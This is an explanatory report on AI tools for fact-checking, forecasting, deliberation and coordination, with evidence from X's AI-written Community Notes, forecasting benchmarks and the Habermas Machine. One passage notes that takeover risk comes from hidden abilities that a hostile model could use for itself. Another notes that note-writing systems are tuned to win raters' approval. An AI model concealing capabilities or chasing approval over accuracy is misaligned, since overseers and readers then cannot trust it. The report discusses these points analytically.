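# Using AI to improve human reasoning, decision-making and coordination

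## The proposal and the argument for building these tools early

Some researchers and funders want to use AI to help people reason, make decisions and reach agreements. The proposed tools would check a claim while someone reads it, estimate how likely an epidemic is, look for a deal that two rivals would both accept, or confirm that a country is keeping to a treaty without exposing its other secrets. Many would run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, answer questions and, with added software, search and act. Advocates want these tools to be widely used before AI acquires more dangerous abilities.

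Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or what is likely to happen, and building them with AI is called "AI for epistemics". Coordination tools help people with different interests reach and keep agreements. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi classes fact checkers and forecasting systems as epistemic tools, and negotiation assistants and treaty monitors as coordination tools.

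The danger that advocates want to prepare for usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

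Differential technological development means trying to make protective technologies arrive before the dangers they address. In principle, one could slow the dangerous technology or speed up the protective one. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours speeding up the protective one, arguing that a single team can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas a delay fails if one capable developer carries on. Delaying a technology also antagonises everyone who wants it.

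### MacAskill's list and the case behind it

William MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. His *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025) urged the movement to take on a wider set of causes. It listed sixteen, including "AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination", AI-driven persuasion and the risk of AI-enabled coups. He calls the list illustrative, leaves it unranked and does not expect the causes to get equal weight. His only comment on the reasoning, decision-making and coordination entry is a footnote saying that work on it can help with many of the other causes. He also warns that the newer areas have few organisations or fellowships to join, and expects most people to follow other careers until that changes.

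For his reasons, he refers readers to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, especially its sixth section. The paper starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that, on the trends of early 2025, the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of given ability became ten times cheaper and the hardware available for running models grew 2.5 times. If growth like that continues until AI contributes as much research as people do, total effort then climbs very steeply, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

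People and institutions would not speed up to match. The paper compares this to living through the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

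Some problems may arrive before the AI that could deal with them, which is a reason to build these tools early. AI might damage public reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the damage, and a small group might seize a country with the help of systems well short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Officials also need time to change procurement rules and get used to a new kind of adviser. One argument for waiting is that superintelligence, if it arrives and does what people want, could build better tools than anyone can build now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some kinds of work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster.

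The sixth section therefore recommends accelerating good uses of AI, including assistants that check claims and arguments in real time, better-than-human forecasters, policy advisers, and tutors for politicians. The recommendation takes up only two paragraphs and rests almost entirely on the earlier argument about speed. The two authors believe that an intelligence explosion will probably happen before 2100, and that it could well start within ten years. They add that little would be lost on much of the preparation if the explosion never came. That seems right for a good fact checker, which would be useful at any pace of change.

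### The argument in four premises

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) makes the fullest case for building these tools early. Forethought published the paper in the same week of March 2025, and it also covers applications aimed at single threats, such as automated AI safety research and screening for dangerous pathogens. Combined with the argument about speed, its reasoning about epistemic and coordination tools is as follows.

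1. AI progress will compress important decisions into less time than people and institutions normally take over them.
2. Certain AI tools would improve those decisions.
3. Deliberate work can move the arrival of a given tool by months, and sometimes by more.
4. When AI is advancing quickly, a shift of months can put a protective capability ahead of the danger it addresses.

If all four hold, then people who worry about the dangers have reason to work on the tools now.

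The claim that AI tools would improve decisions assumes that the tools will give good answers and that people will decide better because of them. In support, Qureshi points to decades of ignored climate science, slow responses to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that every side later regretted. Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often fight, even when a settlement would be better for both sides, because they cannot share information or make promises that the other side will believe. A trusted verification system would directly address that problem. Ignored climate science is a much less encouraging case, since good answers were already available. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that government officials could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, but choose advisers largely based on personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideology.

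Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are fairly modest about how much anyone can speed up the arrival of these tools. They find it hard to imagine bringing a key application forward by decades, because companies tend to build valuable products soon after they become feasible. In their judgement, the most obviously profitable applications might arrive a few weeks or months earlier. The gain might be many months or even years for tools that few customers will pay for, that are hard to envision, or that face some other obstacle. They don't test these estimates against past technologies. Qureshi offers one historical case, the mRNA vaccines, which reached the public only in late 2020 although researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s. This case shows that a feasible product can go unbuilt for years, but it is weaker evidence that a small group of outsiders could have hurried it,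 since a pandemic and a great deal of public money brought the vaccines to the public.

### Four ways to hurry a tool

The most direct way to advance these tools is to create data and evaluations for them. Models get better at a task when developers have good examples of it and a way to score attempts. Someone who wants AI to help people avoid serious mistakes might collect a dataset of identified errors, and someone who wants better negotiation tools might write a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. A score lets a system learn by automated practice, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself, and gives companies a measure to compete on.

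Developers can also add software around an existing model, called scaffolding, that breaks a job into steps, for example, or lets the model look things up and check its own work. The next generation of models may make a particular scaffold unnecessary. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worth building if the improvement comes during a critical period, or if the scaffold helps produce good training data for later systems.

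The next proposed method is to persuade AI companies and governments to reserve some compute, the processing power that AI uses, for protective tools. As AI does more of the research and development, whoever allocates compute also decides which applications advance. Although the proposal describes its methods as generally needing nobody else's agreement, this one needs the agreement of a few powerful organisations.

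The last lever is removing barriers that have little to do with AI. A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a brand that people trust, and institutions may need to prepare to adopt it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models, and better models would not have changed that.

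Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt leave out learning algorithms and, in most cases, the basic architecture of models. Advances in these areas are too general to speed up one application in particular, and they would also make the dangers arrive sooner.

### A worked example of the timing

To use invented numbers, suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in month 24 and a tool for verifying an agreement to restrain it will arrive in month 27.

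| Case | Danger arrives | Tool arrives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months unprotected |
| Tool comes 2 months sooner | Month 24 | Month 25 | 1 month unprotected |
| Tool comes 6 months sooner | Month 24 | Month 21 | Tool is 3 months ahead |
| Tool comes 6 months sooner, danger 4 months sooner | Month 20 | Month 21 | 1 month unprotected |

Getting the tool two months earlier shortens the exposed period from three months to one, but the tool still arrives after the danger does. This prevents most of the harm if harm accumulates month by month, but none of it if the harm is a single irreversible event in month 24, because the tool arrives in month 25.

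If the work brings the tool forward by six months, the tool arrives before the danger. But if the same work also brings the danger forward by four months, the net gain is only two months, and the world is again exposed for one month, as it was after the far smaller effort. The world is worse off than in that case, because the danger arrives in month 20 and everyone has had four months less to prepare in other ways.

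If nobody intervened, the tool would arrive *g* months after the danger. When the work brings the tool forward by *s* months and the danger forward by *d* months, the tool comes first only if *s* − *d* is greater than *g*. Here *g* is 3, so a six-month speed-up is enough when *d* is 0 but not when *d* is 4.

Adoption also takes time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that a capability has to come early enough for people to build on it, as well as in the right order. If governments need four months to turn a working verification tool into a working agreement, the tool finished in month 21 provides protection in month 25, one month too late. Cutting those four months to two would do as much good as finishing the software two months sooner.

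Because nobody knows when the tool or the danger will arrive, a small speed-up is worth something even without proof that it will be decisive. Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it. It then has a 50% chance of coming first. Gaining two months on the danger raises that chance to about 58%, and gaining six months raises it to 75%. The argument fails if the tool would have come first anyway, if it is too far behind for any achievable speed-up to close the gap, or if the work hastens the danger about as much as it hastens the tool.

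### Why early work might last

The benefit of a speed-up described so far is temporary, because the tool would eventually have been built anyway. In Forethought's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), Lukas Finnveden gives three reasons why early work could have lasting effects.

A good tool may find few users if it arrives after people have locked in their views. Finnveden expects many people to rely on AI assistants to filter what they read, partly as a defence against manipulation. Some will ask their assistants to shield them from opinions they find reprehensible, including correct ones, and some communities may press their members to do the same. If reasoning gets bad enough, people may also lack the judgement to notice that better tools exist.

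Reputation also takes time to build. An institution that wants people to trust it in several years' time may have to start compiling a track record now, and whoever fills a niche first may keep an advantage over later rivals. (The same reasoning suggests that a bad early product could hold its place for a long time, or put people off the whole category.)

The most interesting of the three arguments is that people should agree on methods before they see the results. On many controversies, nobody yet knows which side an AI-based method will favour, so opponents might still agree that a method is reliable and that everyone should give its results some weight. Once the results are in, people who dislike them have a motive to deny that the method works. For example, legislators would find it much harder to dismiss a forecasting system if both parties had accepted it before it produced any forecasts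 about their policies.

These effects don't depend on the tools arriving a few months before a particular danger, so they support early work even if the timing argument turns out to be weak. But they require people to use and trust the tools.

### Five groups of tools

Forethought later described in more detail what it wanted people to build. Its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, which began in February 2026, covers nineteen technologies in five loose groups.

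- Tools for collective epistemics show readers how far to trust a claim or a speaker, for example by attaching context to misleading posts, tracing data to its origin or displaying a public figure's record of accuracy.
- "Angels-on-the-shoulder" are personal assistants that help someone decide well in the moment, whether by preparing a briefing or by giving a warning before an action the person may regret.
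- Tools for strategic awareness provide forecasts, explore the likely results of a plan and gather intelligence from public sources.
- Coordination technology helps groups find points of consensus, negotiate complicated bargains and meet people with whom they could usefully cooperate.
- Assurance and privacy technology settles disputes and verifies compliance, in part through structured transparency, meaning arrangements that let a party check one specific fact without seeing the rest of the data.

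Most of these tools would help the people who use them, but Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* says the most promising epistemic tools would work mainly by changing the incentives of people who speak in public. A politician who knows that software will check every claim and display the results has a reason to be careful, even if few voters ever look. Testing whether a fact checker gives correct answers would not show whether it makes speakers more careful.

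### Will companies build them anyway?

AI companies are already competing to make models that reason well, and customers will pay for many of the products on Forethought's list. Extra effort might therefore only displace work that someone else would have done. The appendices to the March 2025 paper acknowledge that corporate investment may far outweigh a philanthropic project, that automation may later make the same work trivially easy to repeat, and that a change in the technology may make it obsolete, as deep learning did with an earlier generation of translation software.

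The replies are mostly advice about which projects to choose. Companies may take a year or two to fill a gap, and that delay might matter. Projects can build tools that customers will not pay for, and can favor lasting inputs such as good datasets over software written for one model. Qureshi notes that traders will pay for forecasts that make them money, while there is much less commercial demand for forecasts of other things or for help with ethical reasoning. Forethought's point about incentives strengthens this reply, because if the main benefit of tracking politicians' accuracy goes to the public, no single user has reason to pay what the tool is worth.

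Even so, the objection has grown stronger as AI has taken over more of its own development. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to use enough compute will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly, and that building them will eventually stop being the hard part. On that view, a later model may reproduce in days a fact checker that took a team two years to write. The work most likely to keep its value is work that AI cannot speed up, such as earning a reputation, gathering careful human judgements and preparing institutions to use the tools.

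### Does the work speed up dangerous AI?

The other objection is that better tools could speed up the development of the AI capabilities that worry their advocates. New products attract money and talent to AI. Some abilities also have both helpful and harmful uses. Qureshi observes that a system very good at forecasting might be better at planning, and counts AI that excels at planning among the systems that could disempower people.

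The reply is convincing on money and publicity. Companies already spend billions on general AI, and a handful of small projects will barely change the total. The appendices add that work on something peripheral, such as a negotiation tool, may even draw talented people away from the central research. But the size of the industry doesn't address the worry about technique, because a small team that publishes an excellent benchmark for strategic reasoning gives every large company a new training target. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that training for one test can improve performance on other tasks, and recommend tests where this happens less.

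Finnveden distinguishes work that increases a model's abilities from work that helps people draw out and use the abilities it already has. Finnveden prefers the second kind, because the danger of a takeover comes largely from hidden abilities that a hostile model could use for itself. Getting more out of a model shows its overseers what it can do and gives them more help in supervising it. The two kinds of work can overlap, since the data that a good scaffold produces may go into training the next model.

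Where some spillover is unavoidable, Forethought proposes weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against the harm of having less time before dangerous AI. In terms of the worked example, that means estimating *d* for each project. It is probably close to zero for a program that traces quotations to their sources or checks compliance with a treaty, but it could be substantial for forecasting and strategic planning. Forecasting also needs outside help least, because traders fund it.

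## Tools for checking claims and forecasting events

Tools for checking facts and forecasting events have longer public records than most epistemic tools. X has let AI systems write corrections to posts since September 2025, and publishes the ratings those corrections receive. AI forecasters compete with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Most of this evidence concerns the quality of the tools' answers, and far less concerns whether those answers help people think or act better.

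### How X chooses which notes to show

Community Notes is the system on X in which users write corrections to posts and other users' ratings decide which ones appear. Raters call a note helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Under a simple majority, whichever political side turned up in larger numbers would win. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. It models each rating like this:

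*predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The algorithm estimates all these quantities together by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given, without any input about the raters' politics. In practice, a rater's viewpoint score closely tracks political ideology, with negative scores on the left and positive scores on the right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The product at the end captures approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, and X compares only the helpfulness term with its threshold for display.

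An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The overall average is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of 0, left-leaning raters are at −1, and right-leaning raters are at +1. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Raw approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 approve | 0 of 2 approve | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
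| Note B | 4 of 5 approve | 4 of 5 approve | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

A viewpoint of −0.5 fully explains note A's ratings. The prediction is 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-leaning one. These match the actual ratings, so note A's helpfulness is 0. Viewpoint can't explain note B's ratings, because both sides rate it 0.8 on average, so the 0.3 above the 0.5 baseline counts as helpfulness. Note A got 80% only because most of its raters were on the left. With five raters from each side, it would have got 50%.

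### AI as a note writer

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied it with posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. The software gathered each post's text, date and images, along with any post it quoted or answered. The model Grok 4 Fast then searched the web and X for evidence, instructed to look for sources from across the political spectrum. A second model, GPT-5 mini, decided whether the post needed a note. It dropped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 7% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and final checks covered the links, length and any opinionated phrasing. The writer's input never included other people's notes on the same post.

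The test compared 1,614 of these AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a 0-to-1 scale, the AI notes' average rating was higher by about 0.10 among neutral raters, nearly as much among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The advantage also looks modest when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post. The two ratings were equal 71% of the time, while the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

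Yet X displayed 13.07% of AI notes, compared with 18.02% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, whereas people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

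The number of ratings matters because the algorithm applies a fixed penalty that pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, and this penalty has more effect on notes with fewer ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty has the same effect as adding ten exactly average ratings. If raters put two notes 0.3 above average, the one with 22 ratings would get a helpfulness of 0.21 and the one with 51 would get 0.25. A threshold of 0.23 would let through only the second, although raters liked both equally.

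Li and Bakker tried to remove this handicap by rescoring the notes with ratings only from people who had rated every note on a post. With this rescoring, AI notes scored higher on helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18). They also reached the display threshold slightly more often (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, based on seven months of public data and 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. This seems to contradict the field test, mostly because the two studies counted different human notes. R Street included every human note on any post. Li and Bakker included only human notes on posts that many users had already flagged, and X displayed those notes about twice as often. AI writers therefore do better than human writers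 in general, partly because they work from a better selection of posts, but do worse than people working on the same posts because they start later.

X's rules for AI accounts probably widen the gap R Street reported. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI account's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a hit rate of 20% allows 500, so weak AI writers contribute few notes to the total. Of these comparisons, the one that used the same raters for both groups comes closest to measuring quality, and it shows a small advantage for AI.

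### Does "rated helpful" mean true?

AI-written Community Notes have spread quickly on X. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer, which the Community Notes team runs through several accounts, wrote 52% by itself. This gives one operator a lot of influence, even though human raters still decide which notes appear.

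Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, trained one of the writer's two main models on what people had previously found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will approve a draft, and another withdraws a note if its first few ratings look bad. Almost every stage of the system is therefore designed to win raters' approval, which is reasonable if raters can spot errors but worrying if a neutral tone and a respectable link are enough to satisfy them.

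The best evidence that displayed notes are accurate is a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes were written before AI writers were introduced, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines. In Li and Bakker's data, critical raters chose the label "incorrect" about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). The AI notes did better on sources and unbiased language. Their higher ratings are therefore weak evidence that they are more accurate, and an audit in which experts checked the facts would be more useful than many more ratings.

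AI note writers also correct posts that need no correction. Critical raters marked 36.6% of Li and Bakker's AI notes as "note not needed", compared with 25.7% of human notes. R Street describes one AI note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

There is some evidence that notes change people's behaviour. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a post. If AI notes have a similar effect, they help mainly by increasing the number of notes. The number of notes X displays each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, and in June no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. A drop in sharing doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate, but few other tools in this field have been shown to change behaviour.

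### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are easier to score than corrections, because we eventually learn what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

If someone gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that don't, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. The Brier score is their average, about 0.163. Saying 50% every time would give a worse score of 0.25. Squaring penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising the first forecast from 80% to 95% would have improved that question's score by less than 0.04, but would have worsened it by about 0.26 if the event hadn't happened.

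ForecastBench, the benchmark at the centre of the argument over AI forecasters, converts the Brier score into an index by taking its square root, subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and the forecaster above scores about 60.

### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The benchmark takes some questions automatically from data series such as stock prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The market and forecasting-site questions more often need judgement about one-off events.

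The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another LLM reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

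Overall, the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish Cassi from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, but the institute reads the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Even so, parity came sooner than the institute had expected. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated the trend and projected parity for November 2026.

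The human forecasts in the comparison are old and rather few. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), it was still gathering forecasts in mid-October, when the index stood at 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. Until the new results are out, the scores for superforecasters and the best AI come from different questions, roughly two years apart.

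Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the claim on this ground and several others. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its points are good. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment also complains that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. Finally, it objects that AI systems may be copying market prices.

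### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same new questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. In the scores below, zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative number means the professionals were more accurate.

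| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professional forecasters lead AI "by a large margin". That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but the last two seasons no longer support it. The spring comparison used 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval (−4.87 to 2.37) includes zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, so the professionals' lead can't be distinguished from chance.

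The best individual humans still beat the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the spring, and professionals took the top four places in the summer. All the spring questions resolved within a few months, so they provide little evidence about longer-range forecasting. But this contest is fairer than ForecastBench's, and its results are much the same.

### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

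ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on market questions, so a system can score well by repeating what traders already believe. The institute once found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus tested 527 entries, human and AI, against the price each was shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

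Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, each beating the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Those results deserve some weight because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters weeks earlier. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports an earlier test on questions with known answers, with filters to keep later information out of the searches. Murphy's own system beat the price in that test, but Cassi and the other outside systems did not.

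Murphy's figures also suggest that such a system can add information to a market price even when its own forecasts are worse than the market's. On market questions, the price alone scored 81.5 on the index. The system scored 77.1 when it couldn't see the price and 84.2 when it could. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) similarly describes another system that did worse than the market by itself but improved on the market when combined with it.

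So where a busy market exists, a decision-maker can get most of the benefit by reading the price. Advocates of these tools care more about questions that have no market, where the systems must forecast without a price. ForecastBench's baseline models do this badly. Dominus calculates that they score 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Murphy's score of 77.1 shows that a system with good search can do much better, though it comes from a different set of questions.

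Decision-makers also tend to ask what will happen *if* they adopt a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. Alexander adds that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. This weakness matters because AI forecasting is supposed to help people through a period of very fast AI progress.

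### Do people judge better with AI help?

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) doubts that a bare probability, even one as good as a superforecaster's, is much use to someone making a decision, because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would change the odds. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, expects AI to help here, since it can answer follow-up questions that would take a human team weeks. That is plausible, but it's a prediction about users that would need testing.

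There doesn't seem to be a good experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gives people a current AI fact checker or forecaster, measures whether their own judgements improve, and records what they do when the AI is wrong. An older experiment gave 991 people an assistant that ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and their forecasts became 24% to 28% more accurate. This is encouraging, but the model is several generations out of date, and comparing people with and without help can't show whether they added anything to the AI's own forecasts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a 2025 lab study in which Mohammadi and Yasseri found that argumentative feedback from AI helped people write better notes. This result doesn't show whether the writers became any better at judging claims.

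Average accuracy can also hide over-reliance. If a reader working alone judges 70 of 100 claims correctly and an AI judges 90 correctly, the reader can improve from 70 to 90 by copying the AI. But if the reader alone would have correctly judged seven of the ten claims the AI gets wrong, copying loses those seven correct judgments, and a propagandist who knows which claims the AI misjudges can concentrate on them. To detect this, an experiment would have to score readers separately on the claims the AI gets wrong, and compare AI-assisted readers with both the AI alone and unaided readers.

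People who only read an AI's forecast may also miss the benefits of making their own. Harford points to research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because forecasting well requires an open mind.

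## Tools for deliberation, negotiation and verification

People who agree on the facts may still want different things. Researchers have tested AI far more on helping such people find common ground than on helping them bargain or check that the other side is keeping a deal.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an LLM system that writes statements a divided group can endorse. Its developers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated election among draft statements. A group of about five people takes 15 minutes per question.

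1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many candidate group statements (32, for example).
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
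6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The participants rank those too, and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The vote count uses the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts head to head. Suppose three drafts are near-identical compromises, and a fourth pleases two members of a five-person group but comes last with the other three. If only first choices counted, each compromise might get one vote and the fourth draft would win with two. Head to head, each compromise beats it by three to two. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and found that this simulated election contributed most to the statements people endorsed.

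For the main experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) recruited 5,734 people in Britain and used a model that was already old. In 75 of the groups, one member was trained to act as mediator and promised a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this was a fairly undemanding comparison for the AI.

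The groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. The gap grew by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five five-person groups. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge. But groups converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement as when they preferred the machine's, which suggests that the benefit comes from private mediation, whoever does it. The machine's advantage is that it takes seconds and could in principle handle hundreds of people.

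The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of each group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after the critiques. But the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed can agree on something false.

### Later tests and deployments

Results from live discussion are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed, in groups of three, how to divide $7,200 of real money among charities. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout. Adding an AI facilitator to the five-minute chat did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. They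 said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal in the transcripts. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the result.

This study used small general-purpose models as facilitators and gave participants no time to write or criticise a statement in private, so it wasn't a repeat of the 2024 experiment. But it does show that a group's satisfaction is poor evidence that the tool helped the group decide.

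Private preparation may be a better use of AI than live facilitation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI to reflect on their own views before the group discussion. Discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most extreme opinions in all three experimental conditions, and most in the groups that had prepared with AI. Opinions moved in the same direction in every condition, so there was no sign that the AI steered people. Closer agreement doesn't by itself show that the groups reasoned better.

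Using AI to pass on a minority's views can backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in South Korea with 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. When an AI paraphrased the junior's private messages to hide who had written them, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they came from a machine.

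Public bodies have begun using AI tools for deliberation. The London borough of Camden held a consultation on social care from September 2025 to March 2026, as part of a trial led by the think tank Demos. More than 1,200 residents took part in the first phase, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. In Colorado, the city of Fort Collins used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, according to Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026). Weinberg warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and exaggerate agreement, and that few public institutions have staff who could audit them.

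A more radical design removes people from most of the discussion. On the public platform Habermolt, an AI agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements on that person's behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, analysed 140 deliberations and found that opinions were more alike when agents wrote them from memory than when agents first interviewed their users about the topic (average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if agents fill gaps in their knowledge with a model's default opinion, a consensus among thousands of them may partly reflect that default.

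### Informing or persuading

An AI that helps people deliberate will change some of their minds, and the change alone doesn't show whether the AI informed or manipulated them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests comparing the change with opinion changes in a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issue in small groups and questions competing experts. People who disagree about which opinions are right might still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

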